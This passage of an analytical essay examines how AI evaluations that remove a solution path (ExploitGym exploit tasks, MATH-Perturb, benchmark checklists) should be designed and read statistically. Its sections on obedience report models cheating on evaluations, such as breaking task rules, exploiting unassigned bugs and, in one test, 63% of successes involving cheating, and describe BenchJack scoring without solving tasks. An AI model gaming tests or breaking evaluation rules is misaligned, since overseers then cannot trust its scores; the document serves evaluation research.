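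The models are also hard to compare because each had a different set of tasks to repeat. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on 91 tasks, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 on 29 that Mythos Preview did not. Comparing them on the 91 shared tasks would be fairer, because neither model would have an easier set, but the published figures don't separate those tasks from the rest.

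The time limit may also affect the results. Even without the defences, Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits well after the second hour, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. Defences add work, so if the rerun had the same two-hour limit, Mythos Preview may have failed some tasks because it needed more time rather than because it had no other method.

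The results also don't show which defence stopped an agent. An evaluator can turn on each defence separately, but Wang and colleagues publish only the combined effect. A model that fails with all of them on might have succeeded against any one of them alone.

### Can the tasks be solved?

A fair ablation must leave at least one solution, and ExploitGym doesn't guarantee one even with the defences off. Wang and colleagues don't have a complete exploit for every task, and they say some of the assigned vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. An agent that correctly recognises an impossible task and stops gets the same score as one that gives up on a solvable task.

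At least 239 of the tasks are solvable, because the models solved that many between them, counting the six-hour runs. Mythos Preview solved 157, which is 17% of all the tasks and 66% of those 239, so its success rate on solvable tasks is probably between those two figures. Some failures also have nothing to do with skill, since GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

The minimum is much lower for the defended version. The table's successes total 69, but they may cover fewer tasks, because two models can solve the same task.

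### How reliable is the judge?

The main score depends on how well the judge can tell one vulnerability from another. Wang and colleagues used two judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6. To check the judges, two of the researchers independently examined 59 runs that had captured the secret, then settled any disagreements. They couldn't decide about one run. Of the other 58, they concluded that 30 had used the assigned vulnerability and 28 had not.

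The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the researchers on all 58 runs, and the Claude judge agreed on 56. In both of its errors, Claude accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug. It wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs it should have rejected, or 7%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 1% to 24%.

For most models, both judges assessed each run. They agreed on 294 of 313 runs, and a person decided the rest. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with only the Claude judge. The highest score in the study therefore comes from runs assessed only by the judge that made the two errors.

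The Claude judge's errors probably don't change which model came first. If the judge wrongly accepts 7% of off-path runs, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted. At an error rate of 24%, about 22 should not have counted, and Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5, which had 120.

The judge is also supposed to reject an agent that copies a known public exploit, but the researchers checked only whether each run had triggered the assigned vulnerability. Some kernel tasks come from a Google programme that publishes working exploits. A model that remembered one of these could use the right vulnerability without developing the exploit itself, and the 58 runs don't show whether the judges would notice.

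Anthropic later used a weaker procedure in its system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), where each model judged its own runs. Anthropic mentions in both cards that experts had validated the judge, but Wang and colleagues validated only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. A newer model may well be better at reading code, but if it misunderstands a program and exploits the wrong bug, it may make the same mistake when it judges the run. Because the judge changes with each model, part of a difference in scores could also come from the judges.

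### Later scores

Scores have risen quickly since May. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9% with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours. It reported 15.1% for GPT-5.5, compared with 13.4% in the original study. By September, OpenAI had reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 28.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. The Fable 5.1 score is probably for Mythos 5.1, the same model without the safeguards that block this kind of work.

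If OpenAI kept the rule about assigned vulnerabilities, 42.4% is about 370 or 380 tasks, depending on the benchmark version. That is far more than the 239 that all the earlier models had solved between them, so many of the earlier failures must have come from the models' limits and not from impossible tasks.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because the test has changed. The same September comparison gives GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, 3.4 points below its best score in July. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company had since moved the test to a new internal implementation with stronger isolation and monitoring, which may explain the drop. The July tests also ran on a faster version of OpenAI's service than customers could use, so the models could do more work within the time limit. Anthropic's recent cards use 869 tasks instead of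 898.

The later results also don't show how often newer models reach the goal another way. In its July and September cards, Anthropic counts only exploits that used the assigned vulnerability, and OpenAI gives a single percentage for each model. A model that scores higher than Mythos Preview may be better at exploiting the assigned vulnerability, or it may switch to other flaws less often. The total number of secrets captured would help distinguish these explanations.

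## How the tests can be made comparable

Claude Mythos Preview kept 29% of its ExploitGym successes when the evaluators turned on security defences, and o1-mini kept 83% of its score on the hard problems in MATH-Perturb. These figures don't show that o1-mini's capability runs deeper, because ExploitGym used standard defences and reran only solved tasks, whereas MATH-Perturb targeted each problem's known solution.

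Before reading a drop in score as a sign of shallow capability, we need to know six things about the test:

- how the evaluators chose the path they removed
- whether they really closed it
- whether the ablated version still has a solution
- whether the ablated version is harder for everyone, including solvers who never relied on the path
- whether the model obeyed, if the evaluators only told it not to use the path
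- how much the score varies from run to run when nothing changes

The table lists the published evidence on each item for nine tests. "No ban" means the evaluators changed the problem or the environment, so the model had no instruction to obey.

| Test | Choice of path | Closure | Remaining solution | Difficulty for everyone | Obedience | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb | Known solution | Annotators' judgment | Two annotators checked each answer | No measure | No ban | Repeats on a few problems |
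| Canonical completions | Formula, tested as each model's default | Program checks or proof | Exhaustive search or proof | Control version, but simpler | No ban | Several trials per problem |
| CreativeBench | Solutions by GPT-4.1 | Judge model | Working program for each set of bans | No measure | No separate figure | First answer only |
| Tools that stop working | Fixed order of tool groups | Calls to other groups fail | One group always works | Same job for every group | No ban | Up to 16 runs per model |
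| Rare languages without generators | Method of the strongest agents | No shell or other tools | Generated programs solve nearly all problems | No measure | No ban | Repeat sessions |
| BrowseComp without leaks | Leaks in successful runs | Blocked sources | Agents solved 8 of 11 again | No measure | No ban | One rerun |
| SWE-Bench Pro without later history | Known leak | No later history or internet | Doubtful for about 30% of tasks | No measure | No ban | Five runs per version |
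| Firefox without two bugs | Successes of Mythos Preview | Unclear if the bugs went or only their crashes | 11 full successes | No measure | No ban | One set of trials |
| ExploitGym with defences | Standard defences | All defences on together | Certain only for tasks that models solved again | No measure | Judge checks the vulnerability used | One attempt per task |

The biggest gap is that none of the nine tests compares the difficulty of its two versions using people, or any other solvers, who never learned the usual method. Luchins made this comparison in his water-jar experiments by including an unpractised control group. Among the tests for agents, Ye's comes closest because all three groups of tools do the same job.

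This gap also exists outside path ablation. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science, and checks its own methods against a published list of good practice. The main shortcoming it reports is the lack of a baseline from human researchers.

### What a drop in score measures

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with a team of 29 expert reviewers. Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 32.4% compared models with people. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out work that companies publish themselves, such as the system cards with the Firefox and BrowseComp results.

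One of its eight recommendations is to measure only the intended skill. Many benchmarks also require other skills, such as following complicated instructions, which can disproportionately lower weaker models' scores. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the extra skill separately, as Wu and colleagues did with their comprehension checks for base 9. In a programming test with bans, the extra skill is obeying several rules at once, and CreativeBench has no separate score for it.

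Editing an old competition problem can also make its arithmetic harder. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. In the MATH-Perturb example about the range of a function, only the hard version has square roots in its answer, so a model could choose the right method and still make a mistake with the roots.

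Bean and colleagues also ask anyone who modifies a dataset to explain the changes and compare scores on the old and new versions. MATH-Perturb meets this request, but CreativeBench doesn't.

### Whether the model kept off the path

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) searched its own cybersecurity tests for cheating, which it defines as going outside the scope of the task or breaking its rules to reach the goal. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. The rate varied between models but didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. A ban may therefore affect two equally capable models differently if one is more obedient.

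When AISI asked models about these attempts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning had often not mentioned the attempts. Asking a model therefore can't establish whether it obeyed. AISI had another model read the full record of each run, and treats the resulting counts as minimums because that model can miss cases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched its past test records in the same way. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which assigns agents a known vulnerability. Rates this low could not explain most of the drops in path-ablation tests. But rates vary greatly between benchmarks. In Cursor's test on SWE-Bench Pro,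 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes involved cheating.

The CVE-Bench cases also show how much scores can depend on the prompt. Agents had crashed the target server without using the assigned vulnerability, but CAISI had never told them they had to use it. The revised prompt in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* states this rule and warns that any other route counts as a failure. Two evaluators could assign the same vulnerability and get different scores because only one had stated the rule.

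CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting. CAISI now asks benchmark developers to publish what agents may use and which rules belong in the prompt. It also found that the models it used to review transcripts spotted unintended solutions more reliably when they could see the intended one.

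### Comparing the same tasks in both versions

Scores vary from run to run even when the task stays the same, yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the standard methods and recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their total scores. The same method can compare one model's scores on two versions of each task.

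In an invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks in both versions.

| | Solves ablated version | Fails ablated version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves default version | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Fails default version | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Each success scores 1 and each failure 0. Let dᵢ be the default score minus the ablated score on task i. This is 1 for the 24 tasks that the model solved only in the default version, −1 for the 4 that it solved only in the ablated version, and 0 for the other 72. The average difference is

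d̄ = (24 − 4) / 100 = 0.20,

which is a drop of 20 percentage points. The *standard error* estimates how much this average would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with a new set of similar tasks. For n tasks, it is

SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))] = √[24 / (100 × 99)] = 0.049.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, so it runs from about 10 to 30 points.

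If the evaluator published only the totals, a reader would have to treat the 80% and 60% as if they came from separate sets of tasks:

SE = √[(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 100] = 0.063.

The interval would then run from about 8 to 32 points. Pairing narrows it because tasks that are hard in one version tend to be hard in the other, so comparing each task with itself removes much of the variation in difficulty. An evaluator who reran only the 80 tasks solved in the original version would miss the four that the model solved only in the ablated version.

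### How many runs and tasks are enough

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of random variation. *Prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise* comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was typically larger.

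Repeating the test can therefore make smaller differences between models detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single runs is statistically significant. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. A few attempts give much of the benefit. In Miller's example, where the chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

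Data noise matters for path ablation because a claim about depth of capability is meant to apply to tasks outside the test. Wang notes that it doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the particular questions in the test. The choice of which path to remove adds variation that these formulas don't measure. Anthropic removed one pair of Firefox bugs, and repeating the trials without that pair wouldn't show what would have happened if it had removed a different pair.

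The usual formula also assumes that the results are independent. Miller shows how to adjust it for questions that come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error. The Firefox test also has groups, with five trials for each of 50 starting points. If all 250 trials were independent, Sonnet 4.6's rise from 11 successes to 30 would be a gain of 7.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 12. If the five trials from each starting point always had the same result, the test would amount to only 50 trials, and the interval would run from −3 to 18, which includes no change. The correct interval is probably between these two, but calculating it requires the results for each starting point.

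Small tests need different methods for estimating uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against using the usual confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

The problem is most obvious at success rates of 0% and 100%, where the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. GPT-5.4 solved none of its 15 V8 tasks in ExploitGym with the defences on, so the formula would imply that its true success rate is exactly zero. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 20%.

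### Why the share kept can mislead

Dividing the ablated score by the default score gives the share of success that a model kept. This makes it easier to compare models that start from different scores, but the result is unstable when the default score is near zero. Sonnet 4.6 had 30 successes without the two Firefox bugs, which is 273% of its original 11 successes but only 136% of the 22 in Anthropic's later run of the default version. The ratio halved even though the ablated result stayed the same. The gain in percentage points also shrank considerably, from 7.6 to 3.2, but it gives a better idea of how few trials were involved.

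When a model's success rate starts near 100%, the share of successes it keeps can make an important change look trivial. A model that falls from 99% to 98% keeps about 99% of its successes, but its failures double. If it falls from 50% to 49.5%, it keeps the same share, but its failures rise by only 1%.

A default version that is too easy also can't separate models. All the models in Sharma and Chopra's programming test solved 79 or 80 of the 80 problems in Python. The share of its Python score that a model kept in Brainfuck is therefore almost identical to its Brainfuck score, and the Python result adds little information about how far ahead of the others it started. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score, which would at least let readers see when a ratio depends on only a few successes.

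### What existing standards ask for

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which *Automating ML for Science* used. For closure, the checklist asks developers to keep agents away from the correct answers. For the remaining solution, it asks them to provide an automatic solver, which helps show that the task works, and for random variation, it asks them to report statistical significance. It also asks for suitable baselines, which could help with difficulty.

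Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. In τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because those requests were impossible and the grader only checked that the records stayed the same. If removing a path makes a task impossible and the grader passes agents that do nothing, a weak agent can seem to have kept its ability.

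The other case is OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks. After its release, changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. An evaluator who ran the default version before such a change and the ablated version after it could mistake the drop in score for a lack of depth in the agent's capability. The checklist therefore includes freezing a benchmark's environment at release.

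*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that searches benchmarks for ways of scoring without doing the task. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. An evaluator who removes one shortcut from such a benchmark may leave many others open. The paper also provides a checklist of 30 questions on topics such as isolation, permissions and grading.

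After alternating rounds of BenchJack audits and repairs, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws. But an audit can't prove that no shortcut remains. It also covers only ways to avoid the work, so it wouldn't show whether a task has a second legitimate method, which an evaluator needs to know before removing the first.

Government guidance has focused on ordinary benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomes the draft's support for releasing transcripts, which would let readers check which path an agent took. The researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off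 between cost and uncertainty. They want it to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models.

They also want benchmarks to support systematic changes, such as reworded instructions, different data formats and failed connections to outside services. Failed connections are the closest of these to path ablation, since the agent may have to find another way to get the information.

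In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders when comparing models, though the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Anthropic's latest ExploitGym scores don't meet this standard, because each model graded its own runs. The guidance doesn't cover agent tests or how to interpret results, although it says that many of its practices also apply to agents.

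CAISI's advice on cheating is the most useful on obedience, because CAISI asks evaluators to state their rules and enforce them. Neither checklist covers how an evaluator chose which path to remove, and neither do Bean and colleagues or NAAIMES. Several of these sources recommend baselines, but none recommends having independent solvers attempt both versions of a task.

Statistical estimates of difficulty can only partly replace such solvers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models to estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, illustrates the approach with 22 language models on three benchmarks. But estimates based on language models' results can't distinguish difficulty from a habit the models share. If all 22 models had learned the same standard method, any question that method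 couldn't solve would look hard, even if people found it easy.

### A fixed set of tasks or a new path for each model

A fixed public set of ablated tasks, such as the 279 hard problems in MATH-Perturb, gives every model the same test. Other researchers can check the solutions, find mistakes, repeat the runs and test newer models. CAISI similarly argues for publishing a benchmark's rules so that outsiders can suggest changes when they discover a new loophole.

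The main risk is that developers will train on the published tasks. Bean and colleagues expect this contamination even when developers act in good faith. They add that researchers tend to adopt techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so methods gradually become fitted to it.

Training on published tasks is especially damaging for path ablation, because a hard perturbation tests flexibility only while its solution is unfamiliar. A model that learns the solution in training can solve the altered problem as routinely as the original. The gap between the two scores then closes, although the model may be no better at coping when another method fails. A fixed set of tasks can also become outdated if newer models prefer a path that it leaves open.

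If the evaluator finds out which method each model uses and removes it, the developer can't train on the exact variant in advance. But two models may then face tasks of very different difficulty, so the evaluator can't rank them by score. It is also expensive if people have to write the new versions, as they did for MATH-Perturb. A fixed set is therefore better for comparing models, though removing each model's own method is better for finding the limits of one.

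Some researchers want to keep the rules fixed and change the questions. *Revive Legacy Scientific Reasoning Benchmark by Growing Perturbation* proposes comparing ways of altering old questions, then packaging those methods so that evaluators can refresh benchmarks at scale. Two of its examples, new numbers and a new story, would often be only simple perturbations. Shi and colleagues' problem generator is more suitable, but it covers only one narrow kind of problem.

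Evaluators can also keep the tasks secret. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some questions, and NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new government programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text. Secrecy makes it harder to train on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the evaluator removed the easiest solution and left another one. CAISI suggests that evaluators publish data on a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest.
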